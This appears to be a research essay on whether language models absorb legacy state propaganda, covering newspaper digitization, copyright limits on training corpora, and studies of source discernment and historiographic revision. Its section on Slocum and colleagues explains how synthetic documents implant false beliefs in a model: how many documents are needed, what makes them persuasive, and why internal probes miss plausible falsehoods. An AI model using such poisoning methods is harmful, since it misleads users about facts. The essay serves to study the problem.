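Even a small rate of character errors can make many words unsearchable. Milligan borrows an example from Simon Tanner, a digitization specialist, in which a page has 500 words and 2,500 characters, and the OCR program gets 98% of the characters right. If each of the 50 wrong characters falls in a different word, only 90% of the words are searchable.

OCR is much less accurate on old print. Milligan quotes the historian Tim Hitchcock's figure for the Burney collection of eighteenth-century newspapers, in which OCR transcribed only 48% of the significant words correctly. Searches can't find the other 52%, and Hitchcock adds that everyone who searches misses the same words.

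Missed articles are a more serious problem than wrong results, because readers can easily skip a wrong result but don't know when an article is missing. Milligan searched for "artistic woodwork", the name of a company whose workers went on strike in 1973, and compared the results with the microfilm. The search had missed an illustrated report at the top of a front page. The full phrase occurred only once in the article, and the OCR program had probably garbled it.

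Newer methods have reduced the problem. For *American Stories*, Dell, Carlson and colleagues (2023) built a new system to transcribe nearly 20 million newspaper pages from the Library of Congress. Their $60,000 computing budget ruled out the most accurate commercial programs. On ten test pages, the system got 5.1% of characters wrong overall and 8.9% in headlines. If each character had an independent 5.1% chance of error, a thirteen-letter name such as Castillo Armas would be transcribed correctly only about half the time. In practice, names should be correct more often, since many of the errors are commas misread as full stops. A spellchecker lowered the overall error rate to 4.4% but made headlines slightly worse, apparently because they contain so many names.

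OCR errors are unevenly distributed. In a separate test on single lines, Dell and colleagues found an error rate of 8.9% for the 1850s and 1.8% for the 1910s. Their system classified about 26 million blocks of article text as illegible and left them out, and these losses varied by place and date. Beelen and colleagues noticed many more OCR errors among the characteristic words of Liberal and Neutral newspapers than among those of Conservative and Independent ones. Cheap newspapers had more errors than expensive ones, so poor paper and ink may be the reason. A developer who filters garbled text out of training data would then also be filtering by newspaper price and, indirectly, by politics.

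Small languages suffer most. Dell and colleagues did not process foreign-language papers at all, because standard OCR programs handle many scripts badly.

### Why the large free collections stop before the Cold War

In August 2026, Harvard Law School Library's Institutional Data Initiative and the Boston Public Library released a newspaper dataset. Cargnelutti and colleagues describe how it was made. Its most recent newspapers date from 1930. English accounts for 97.6% of the text blocks and Yiddish, the next most common language, for 1.2%. Advertisements outnumber articles, but the articles contain about two-thirds of the text.

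Processing all this on rented computers would have cost about $25,000. Using the most advanced commercial models for the OCR alone would have cost $250,000 to $800,000. Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the trading firm Jane Street funded the work without conditions. With costs this low and such wealthy sponsors, money is no longer the main obstacle to turning old newspapers into training text.

Copyright is a bigger one. In the United States, copyright in older published works can last until the end of the 95th year after publication. Everything published in 1930 entered the public domain on 1 January 2026, which is why the Boston dataset stops there. By the same rule, a newspaper from June 1954 enters the public domain on 1 January 2050, and one from October 1965 on 1 January 2061. *American Stories* also includes only papers that are clearly out of copyright, in most cases because they are more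 than 95 years old. Its 65.6 billion tokens come largely from the early twentieth century.

A model therefore can't learn from either collection what newspapers printed about Árbenz's fall or the Indonesian generals, but both cover earlier propaganda. When Dell and colleagues grouped front-page articles by subject, the First World War was the largest story of 1914, 1915, 1917 and 1918. Anyone can now freely train a model on whatever the warring governments planted in American papers in those years.

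Developers use such material. Cargnelutti and colleagues mention *talkie*, a language model trained only on text from before 1931, including books from an earlier Harvard release.

### How Cold War text reaches models anyway

The 95-year rule has a large exception. For much of the twentieth century, an American publisher had to print a copyright notice and later renew the copyright to keep it. Dell and colleagues explain that, outside the most widely circulated newspapers, few publishers did so, because old news had no commercial value. Most local papers published well into the twentieth century are therefore out of copyright. They may still contain protected material from others, mainly comics and serialized fiction, which a dataset maker has to find and remove. The *Newswire* dataset reaches 1977 because it draws on these local papers.

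The exception is wider for 1954 than for 1965 because Congress later made renewal automatic for works published from 1964 onward. A paper from October 1965 is free of copyright only if its publisher left out the notice, while one from June 1954 is also free if the publisher didn't renew the copyright.

The copyright-free text on Guatemala is slanted because it comes from the American press, which mostly followed Washington's account of the coup. Blunter foreign newspapers are each subject to their own country's copyright law. The historians who corrected the record wrote much later, so their books are still in copyright. A developer who used only copyright-free newspapers and books would get much of Washington's account and very little of the correction.

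The public-domain cutoff differs by country. *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 17.7 million documents in Korean, Classical Chinese and Japanese. It treats Korean texts published before 1963 as public domain and includes them in full, among them about 3.5 million newspaper articles from one online news archive. These articles could include South Korean reports on Guatemala in 1954, but not reports on Indonesia in 1965, which fall just after the cutoff.

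National libraries also put later newspapers online for anyone to read. Australia's collection includes the *Canberra Times* for 1954 and 1965. The collection's text is better than OCR alone would produce, because readers can correct it. According to Milligan, more than 9,000 people had corrected 12.5 million lines by May 2012.

An archive that is free to read may still not allow its text to be used for training. Milligan faced a similar restriction with the dissertations, because the database company ProQuest let subscribers read them but not download them automatically. He had to download 1,025 files by hand and run OCR on them again. A large developer can instead pay a publisher for its archive. This is the most likely lawful way for the big newspapers' Cold War coverage to enter a model's training data, but the contracts are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell which years of coverage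 a model was trained on.

Works that US federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States. This puts three publications on Guatemala in the public domain there: the CIA's 1956 brochure of captured documents, the State Department's 1983 documentary volume, which left out the covert operation, and the 2003 volume that added it. A developer who collects government documents in bulk will get all three.

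Reference works can spread government text further. The US government's country studies are handbooks on the history, economy and politics of foreign countries, and began as guides for the Army. Wikipedia's editors have copied passages from the series into articles, and Wikipedia is a standard part of training collections. Unless someone has revised it, a copied passage is only as current as its handbook. The study of Guatemala dates from 1983, so it could draw on *Bitter Fruit* and Immerman's book but not on the CIA's own files. The 1993 study of Indonesia came out after Anderson had published the autopsies, but before Roosa's research on the plot and Melvin's army documents from Aceh. Someone reading such a passage in a current encyclopedia article would have little reason to suspect that it was written in 1983 or 1993.

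### Warnings that stay behind

Cargnelutti and colleagues caution that some of the content in their dataset may be inaccurate and that the collection was not assembled to give a balanced view of any topic. Dell and colleagues recommend against using *American Stories* to train generative models, because of the language and cultural biases of its period. But in their abstract they suggest using it to pretrain a large language model, and the licence lets anyone use it for any purpose as long as they give credit, so a developer could easily overlook the recommendation.

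The Korean corpus has the most direct warning. Song and colleagues write that its North Korean state media contain "political propaganda, censorship, extreme language, and a cult of personality". They also warn that models may learn and reproduce the biases of historical documents in general. They include the North Korean material only for the study of language and say this complies with South Korea's National Security Act.

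For the roughly 210,000 North Korean documents, the corpus supplies only titles, links and other catalogue details, because the texts are still in copyright. The explicit warning about propaganda therefore applies to articles whose full text is missing. The corpus does include the full text of South Korean newspapers from before 1963, including the Korean War years, but gives them only the general caution. Singling out the North Korean material is understandable, since everybody recognizes a North Korean news agency as an arm of the state, but a planted story in an ordinary newspaper is harder to spot and more in need of a warning.

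All three warnings appear in the papers that describe the datasets, not alongside the articles. Each document in the Korean corpus has thirteen fields, including year, source and copyright status, but none for reliability. The Boston dataset marks words from a list of terms about race, ethnicity and immigration, which may help readers find offensive language but not false reports. It has no field for a newspaper's owner or politics, or for whether a censor controlled it. A model trained only on the text field therefore gets the articles without the warnings. If the descriptive paper is also in its training data, the model might learn that the dataset contains errors, but it would have no way to identify which articles are wrong.

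Keeping the current warnings with the text would therefore achieve little. The same sentence applies to 83 million blocks of newsprint, including the weather and the shipping notices, so it doesn't help a model distinguish less reliable articles from more reliable ones. A useful label would have to include specific information, such as that the army ran the paper.

Even specific labels can repeat propaganda. Cargnelutti and colleagues point out that librarians commonly reuse the creator's description of a document. This is often a courtesy that lets communities describe their own records. But a librarian who followed the practice with *Kenjataan2* would have catalogued a British government newsletter as the work of Indonesian patriots in exile.

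## Whether language models treat propaganda as authoritative

The claim that language models treat propaganda as authoritative depends on four premises. State propaganda must be in the models' training data. Training on it must shift their answers. The models must fail to discount it when they have some indication of who issued it. Later work that corrected it must not outweigh it. Researchers have tested all four premises to some degree, but mostly with present-day news or invented facts, so applying their results to a newspaper from 1954 or 1965 requires further argument.

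### State media in the training text

The best evidence comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six linked studies of news that a government has scripted or curated. They call this news "state-coordinated media" because people often use "propaganda" as a political weapon.

The researchers started with two collections of Chinese news. One consists of 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the government. Both commercial and party papers printed these articles, so many readers must have taken them for ordinary reporting. The other consists of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. The researchers then looked for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made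 from web pages.

To compare two documents, they counted every run of five consecutive words in each and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times that run i occurs in each document. The result is 0 if the documents share no run and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. The researchers treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 500 different runs each would have to share 100 of them, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

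By this test, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched the state's text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents on political subjects, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% for keywords that included the names of Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Xi Jinping and institutions such as the National People's Congress. It was near the overall rate for soccer and the weather.

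Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep 88% of the matches. Source laundering often happens on the web before a developer collects any data, because people copy the wording to other sites without naming the source.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorized any of this material. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of state-coordinated media and 993 that were typical of the rest of CulturaX. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to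 predict, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. But a memorized phrase shows only that the words were in the model's training text, possibly in an article that quoted an official slogan to criticize it.

### Whether training on it shifts answers

To test cause and effect, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves. They chose the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had been trained on relatively little Chinese. They gave separate copies additional pretraining, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and random CulturaX pages that belonged to neither group. Each copy then went through the same standard post-training in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China and compared its answers with those of a copy without the extra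 pretraining.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered in Chinese that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose system reflects "people's democracy".

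Waight and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on praise can be expected to produce praise, so the comparison between the training sets is more informative. Scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news about similar events, so the wording mattered as well as the subject. But the random pages also had an effect, which means that Chinese-language text in general is more favourable to the government than what Llama 2 had learned before. Some of that may be ordinary patriotism and some may result from censors removing criticism, but the experiment can't separate the two.

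The shift was largest in Chinese but also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese. This suggested a way to test commercial models. If state media had influenced them, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language and without labels, and picked the one from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time. The researchers then extended the test with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The gap was larger for larger models. The judge picked the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern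 also held for 952 questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last of the six studies covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language, so the country's own media should supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked about 134 questions per country, in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so. Replacing English with Chinese or Spanish gave similar results. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways that could affect what people write online.

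All these percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable than another. They don't measure how much more favourable it was or whether it was false. Two answers could both be accurate and differ only in tone.

The researchers audited the commercial models in 2023 and 2024, and Messing, a co-author, has since reported results for newer ones. The newer models complete the state phrases at much higher rates, and all of them still answer questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and the models' lean toward the government is −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages. This reveals a weakness in the method, because a model that repeats the official line equally in Chinese and English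 would show no gap.

### What carries over to old propaganda

Waight and colleagues studied a government that is still publishing. Even the pages that mention Mao matched recent texts rather than newspapers from his lifetime, so they show how the state writes about its past today. This is relevant to old propaganda because its claims usually survive in later works as well as on their original pages. For example, Indonesia's army put its account of 1965 into a monument, a film and decades of textbooks. Web pages that draw on these later works are much easier to collect than newspapers that are still in copyright.

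The mechanism should also apply to old propaganda, since pretraining works the same way on a sentence from 1965 as on one from last week. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has few speakers elsewhere and is scarce in training data. The Indonesian army's account fits fairly well, and Indonesian is one of the 37 languages in the audit. Washington's account of Guatemala fits poorly because it appeared mostly in English, where it competes with far more text than in any other language. We therefore expect a model to repeat the army's version more often in Indonesian than in English, but none of the six studies tested this.

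Other findings are only weak evidence about old propaganda. A favourable tone toward a government is different from presenting a false story, such as the Gerwani one, as fact. The press-freedom scores measure today's press, so Indonesia's place in the audit doesn't reflect the army's control of newspapers in 1965. And China's censors still remove criticism, whereas historians outside Indonesia have been free to correct the army's account for decades. The six studies make it plausible, but don't demonstrate, that a campaign that ended long ago could still affect a model's answers about an event.

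### Whether models learn to discount a source during training

A model could in principle learn to discount a source without being told to. If pages from one website help the model predict other text, while pages from another make its predictions worse, training might change how much the model learns from new pages on each site. Researchers call this "implicit meta-learning" because the model learns how to learn ("meta-learning") without anyone designing the training to produce that result ("implicit").

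*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) demonstrated the effect with Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model. The researchers gave famous people random strings as aliases and wrote short definitions linking each alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two other random strings, which served as tags for a reliable and an unreliable source. The training text also included questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fit the person named in the definition if it had the reliable tag, and never did if it had the unreliable one.

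In a later stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but without any questions and answers. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. A model that had learned nothing about the tags should have learned both sets of definitions equally well. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs with fresh random strings. It was greater in larger models and when the tags more reliably indicated which definitions were correct.

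When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, though the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages of training.

An old newspaper collection lacks much of what made the experiment work. In the experiment, the tag appeared right beside every claim, whereas digitization often separates an article from its masthead. The model also had no access to the truth, so it treated a source as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. In a collection where army newspapers, government textbooks and the papers that copied them all agree, the army's claims predict the other documents very well. Implicit meta-learning would then lead a model to rely on the army more. It would also lead a model to rely more on a planted story in a usually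 accurate newspaper, because of the paper's good record.

### Whether models discount a source when they read it

Retrieval systems can show a model the source of a text, which gives it a better chance of judging the text's reliability. In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models use that information. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources that ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy tracts. They labeled each document with a web address or other source information and instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

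In the simplest task, the only document that answered a factual question was unreliable, and the other 15 were irrelevant. The correct response was to decline to answer. GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 gave the unreliable document's answer at least 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, giving it 37% of the time when the document came from 4chan and 71% when it was fan fiction.

Models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. When the *New York Times* contradicted fan fiction, o3 failed to give the newspaper's answer in 8% of cases and GPT-4o in 28%. Models that reason at length before answering were clearly better at this, but not reliably better at keeping unreliable material out of summaries. When the unreliable document was fan fiction, about half of o3's summaries included material from it, a larger share than GPT-4o's.

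The models could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini's reasoning stated early on that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still named a grant programme from the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models can often identify the worse source but fail to act on that judgment.

The sources in Ahdritz and Kleiman's synthetic documents, such as fan fiction and encyclopedias, are unusually easy to tell apart. Errors were more common when they used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail into each, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the synthetic documents. They suggest that these pairs were harder because the writing styles were similar. Planted stories in ordinary newspapers would be harder still. If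 an archive contains only the army's version of an event, the model has one bad source and nothing to contradict it, as in the simplest task.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, took a more quantitative approach. Their benchmark, Learn2Discern, uses questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. A model first gives its own answer, P₁. The researchers then tell it that a named news site gave a different figure, ask what it thinks now, and record its new answer, P₂. The size of the change is

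Δ = |P₁ − P₂|.

"Source discernment" is the rank correlation between Δ and the site's reliability. It would be 1 if models always moved further for a more reliable site, and 0 if reliability made no difference. The reliability scores for 132 news sites come from a composite of existing ratings.

Over nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models, source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. When two sites differed in reliability, a model moved further toward the more reliable site's claim only 51 or 52 times in 100. A site's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving toward more accurate claims, but no better at distinguishing between sources. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site published the figure made no difference.

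Part of the problem is that the models are mediocre at judging reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The models also made little use of their own ratings unless they had to produce them before answering. When they did, the changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their ratings. Asking for a rating first is therefore an easy improvement, although the correlation between those changes and the published scores still reached only about 0.09.

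These results seem to conflict with *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), in which Khan, Amani and colleagues found that models had strong preferences between sources. They gave 12 models pairs of news articles with essentially the same content, varied the outlet's name, and asked which article had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets. In a second test, models chose between three real articles about each of 3,855 events, from outlets on the left, centre and right. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models to disregard their preconceptions about the outlets made little difference, and sometimes increased the preference for outlets on the left and in the centre.

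The difference probably comes from the tasks. A question about journalistic standards, unlike one about a number, prompts a model to judge the outlet, especially when the articles are otherwise equivalent. Models seem to have assessments of sources that affect their output when a task calls for them, but mostly don't when the task is only to answer a factual question.

Stronger source preferences would not necessarily help a model handle old propaganda. In 1954, prestigious American newspapers and magazines repeated much of the US government's account of Guatemala, so a model that favored well-known publications would give that account more weight. A source's name also has to be familiar to the model to have an effect. Khan and colleagues report that one small model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name, but only 53% of the time under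 its social media handle. A model that doesn't recognize that handle may well not know that *Berita Yudha* was linked to Indonesia's army.

Models can use a source's track record when they are shown it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models a log of river forecasts from an invented village, in which one villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster, by between 15.5 and 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five also gave the better forecaster more credence on related questions, such as whether a fever came from conditions in the goat pens. The set of questions was small, but the models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the ability is present in fairly capable models.

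A model typically lacks the historical record, so it would need a note that the army ran the newspaper and that the autopsy reports contradict its story. Even with that note, the model would have to weigh how much the lie discredits the newspaper's other claims, some of which were true.

### Whether corrections outweigh the old claim

A model that can't distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones might still get the history right if corrections are more prominent in its training text than the old claim. Ahdritz and Kleiman note that models learn from documents in no particular order. A historian's book therefore has no advantage in pretraining just because it was published after the newspaper it corrects.

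The most useful experiments on this are in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers taught models false facts. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and 24 false claims of varying plausibility. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that described a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

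The method usually worked. The model used the false claim in tasks that depended on it only indirectly, such as writing software for an oven. In most cases it also kept asserting the claim when a second model argued against it for four turns, or when the researchers told it that its recent training had included something false. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were less stable.

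To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues had a model revise them. Starting from poor-quality drafts, they got large improvements by making the documents more consistent with one another and by stating the false claim more directly. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were real and well known, invented, or missing. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

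These findings suggest that a historian's reputation carries little weight in training. If they are equally clear, a page from a university press book and a web page copied from an army textbook may influence a model about equally. Training may even favour propaganda, because the army's account was simple and its publications repeated it in much the same words, while historians qualify their conclusions and disagree about matters such as how much the PKI's politburo knew. A refutation also has to describe the claim it refutes. Whether such differences affect pretraining on real historical texts is untested.

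The number of documents also matters. The models typically began to accept a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. That is similar to the 6,400 articles that shifted Llama 2's answers about China. The average wire story in *Newswire* ran about twelve times, so a single planted story is unlikely to have had this kind of effect through reprints alone. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because both experiments concentrated the documents in a short burst of training. A story that a government repeats in schools for thirty years is more likely to have such an effect.

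Deduplication may not protect against such a story, because it removes reprints but leaves varied retellings in place. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference when the model was asked directly about the false claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in other contexts.

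Most old propaganda describes something that could easily have happened, so it resembles the more believable claims in the experiment, such as a false report that a golfer had turned down an offer. In another test, the researchers looked for a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one for most of the claims, but not for the most plausible ones. A developer therefore could not count on a model's internal activity to show that a claim from old propaganda is false.

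Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false documents after it had already learned the truth, and gave it no further documents supporting the truth, so their experiment does not show that corrections lose to propaganda. It shows that concentrated training can override earlier knowledge, which could be used to correct a model as well as to mislead it. Old propaganda is not added after the truth in this way, and its refutations are in the same training text. For each event, a model's answer will depend on how many documents support each account, how clearly they state it and in which language. There are no published counts of these documents for Indonesia and Guatemala, so it is better to test models by asking them about the events directly, as benchmarks of historical answers do.

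### How much of the claim stands

| Premise | Present-day state media | Legacy state propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the training text | Strong: direct matches in a public dataset and memorized phrases in commercial models | Very likely, but in unknown amounts |
| Training on it shifts answers | Strong for an open model; the best explanation of the pattern in commercial ones | Plausible, but untested for specific events |
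| Models do not discount it by source | Fairly strong, unless the task draws attention to the source or supplies its record | Probably at least as true, because labels are often missing or false |
| Corrections do not outweigh it | Unsettled | Unsettled, and likely to vary by event and language |

The uncertainty about corrections matters most for old claims, because scholars have, by definition, already corrected legacy propaganda. If the corrections are plentiful and clear, a model can answer correctly even though it learned the propaganda and cannot identify who wrote it.

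"Authoritative" is also too strong if it means that models give a claim extra weight because a state issued it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that they do. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, in which a model gives propaganda about the same weight as any other text that is equally common and consistent. That would be enough to produce false answers where the old account still outnumbers its corrections. The Indonesian-language web is an obvious place to test this.

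## Revision, denial and open dispute: which account an answer should give

Testing whether a model describes the events of 1965 correctly requires first deciding what a correct answer is. This is hard because historians and governments both revise their accounts often. A model has to accept some revisions to avoid repeating old propaganda, but if it accepts all of them, it could repeat new propaganda.

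### What separates revision from denial

Revision is a change historians make to their account because of new evidence or better reasoning. Negationism is the denial or falsification of well-established events, and its practitioners usually call it revision. In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker (2008) points out that all historians who do research are "revisionists" in the ordinary sense, since otherwise they would do little but pass on received wisdom.

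Tucker also identifies two kinds of change that don't alter the facts. Historians can change their minds about what is significant, as they did when present-day terrorism renewed their interest in the anarchist bombers of a century ago. They can also judge the same events by different values. An answer may need a new emphasis after either change, but its claims can stay the same.

Negationism, which Tucker calls revisionist historiography, differs in that new evidence has no effect on it. Tucker's explanation is that negationists prefer accounts that relieve their group of guilt or give it heroes, and put these "therapeutic" values ahead of the "cognitive" values that historians put first, such as precision, consistency, and diligence in looking for evidence. Tucker contrasts them with Tomáš Masaryk, who led the Czech national movement but still helped to expose as forgeries some "ancient"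 Czech poems that nationalists loved.

This test requires more evidence than a single page. Readers can't tell from an army newspaper of October 1965 how its editors would have reacted to the autopsy reports, which were still secret. Those editors were spreading a false story about recent events, not denying established ones. The torture diorama that Indonesia's armed forces installed in 1991, when the autopsies were already public, is a much better candidate for negationism. Whether a sentence is propaganda or negationism can therefore depend on when it was published.

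Tucker separates disputes over facts from disputes over interpretation by comparing Holocaust deniers with the German historian Ernst Nolte. Both shift guilt away from the Nazis. The deniers claim that a Western conspiracy fabricated the camps, the documents and the survivors, whereas Nolte accepted the evidence and interpreted Nazism as a response to Soviet communism. Tucker thinks this causal link is weak and compares Nolte to a defence lawyer pleading for leniency after the conviction. An answer can report Nolte's view as one interpretation, along with the objections to it, but it should not present Holocaust denial as another interpretation.

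Real disputes often mix fact and interpretation. In November 2025, CNN Indonesia's *Culture Minister Fadli Zon claims no evidence Suharto involved in 1965 genocide* (2025) quoted the minister as asking, "Who are the perpetrators of the genocide? There aren't any." Whether the killings count as genocide is partly a matter of definition, because the UN convention covers national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but not political ones. The army's own documents largely answer the factual question of whether it organized the killings. A model can fairly describe the word "genocide" as disputed, but it would mislead people if it cast doubt on the killings themselves.

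### Following the newest account

The simplest rule is to give the most recent account. It assumes that later writers have seen everything their predecessors saw and more, and are free to follow the evidence. Both were true of the main corrections in this field. Anderson had the autopsies, John Roosa had evidence on the plot that Anderson had lacked, and Jess Melvin had army files that neither had used. On Guatemala, the State Department's 2003 volume is far better than its 1983 one. Models are also known to rely on outdated information, so preferring recent work seems sensible.

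Indonesia's new official history is a good test of this rule. The Culture Ministry planned to finish it by August 2025, for the eightieth anniversary of independence. In May 2025, Culture Minister Fadli Zon said that it would not change the history of 1965. "The PKI did indeed want to take over power," he said, adding that there was no controversy about it, according to CNN Indonesia's *History rewrite won't change official narrative on 1965, PKI or Madiun Affair* (2025). CNN Indonesia's *Historians warn against rewriting history to erase dark past, state crimes* (2025) reported that historians were meanwhile urging the ministry not to leave out gross human rights violations by the state.

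The ministry held what it called a soft launch on 14 December 2025. The work then had ten volumes and about 8,000 pages, and ran from prehistory to the current president, Prabowo Subianto. Jesi, writing for Universitas Gadjah Mada, counted 123 authors from 34 universities and 11 other institutions. But The Jakarta Post's *An unhistorical history book* (2025) complained that nobody outside the drafting team could read it. The text had been on view only in July, at short public discussions in four universities.

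There is very little evidence of what the draft contains about 1965. Indoleft's *Tracing the left movement in Indonesia, lessons for our struggle* (2025) cites a June 2025 report by the magazine Tempo that the draft adds "PKI" to the name of the 30 September Movement and states that the party was involved. The name matters because many Indonesian textbooks and academic articles dropped "PKI" from it after Suharto fell in 1998. Aidit and a few others were involved but the party as a whole was not, so a fair judgement of the draft depends on its exact wording, which the public has not seen.

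Critics objected to the process as much as the content. *Secrecy shrouds Indonesian government's history book launch* (Indra, 2025) reports that historians and rights activists criticized the secrecy of the launch. The Civil Society Coalition Against Impunity's *Without victims' voices, new Indonesian history book just rulers' narrative* (2025) called the work a "single narrative by the authorities". Agus Suwignyo, who edited the fifth volume, replied that people could assess such concerns only after reading all ten published volumes and comparing them with earlier national histories. He is right that nobody should condemn a chapter without reading it, but nor should anyone treat it as an authority yet. The ministry could have settled the matter by publishing the draft.

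On 31 August 2026 the ministry released five volumes of what had become an eleven-volume series (Antara News, *Indonesia launches five volumes of new national history book series*, 2026). Fadli Zon said that his ministry had deliberately stayed out of the writing (Nugraha, *Kemenbud Pastikan Peluncuran 5 Jilid Buku Sejarah Nasional Bebas Intervensi*, 2026). That may be true, but he had announced the conclusion about 1965 more than a year before any volume appeared. By late September, historians who had read the new volumes were reporting questionable claims and gaps in the chronology (Indra, *Inconsistencies mar Indonesia-centric history books*, 2026). RRI's *Indonesia Enhances Historical Scholarship Through New History Series* (2026) describes these as the first five volumes, and Suwignyo's fifth volume is about the nineteenth century, so the account of 1965 is presumably still to come.

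A search program that ranks pages by date would therefore return a minister's description of an account of 1965 that the public can't check. The problem could grow once the account is published. The released volumes are free to download, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *《印度尼西亚历史：全球浪潮中的民族动态》新书发布会* (2026), while Roosa's and Melvin's books are still in copyright. Suwignyo expects the series to change what schools teach. *Prabowo's textbook overhaul plan fuels revisionism fears* (Indra, 2026) reports concerns that the president's plan to replace school textbooks will serve the same project. Each textbook, lesson plan and exam guide that draws on the series would add another report that comes from the same source.

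Official positions have not moved steadily toward the evidence either. The government was closer to the historians' account in 2000 than in 2025. Abdurrahman Wahid, president from 1999 to 2001, apologized for the killings and tried to lift the 1966 ban on the PKI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Fadli Zon leads the nation to collective amnesia* (2025).

A recent date doesn't guarantee recent scholarship. The same Jakarta Post analysis gives Anderson's view that the generals died in a quarrel within the army, and doesn't mention the later work on Aidit. In a note appended to CNN Indonesia's May 2025 report, the translator James Balowski says that independent historians have long debunked the idea that the PKI was behind the Movement. Both texts rightly reject the official story, but a model that learned from them would be about twenty years out of date on Aidit. Sometimes new accounts also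 contradict each other. Fadli Zon's project prompted Greg Poulgrain to reopen his old files and write *Blood and Silence*, which also appeared in 2025. According to Inside Indonesia's *Book review*, it argues that Suharto had blood on his hands.

A date is a good reason to check whether an account uses evidence that older ones lacked. If it doesn't, its date adds nothing.

### Following the consensus

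A second possibility is to give the account that most historians now accept. In the best argument for this, Tucker argues that agreement is a likely sign of knowledge if the group is large, uncoerced and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that its members have very different backgrounds and no other equally mixed group agrees on something incompatible. Jewish and non-Jewish, German and British, left-wing and right-wing historians all agree that the Holocaust happened. No single bias could explain that, and so many different biases are very unlikely to have led to the same mistake.

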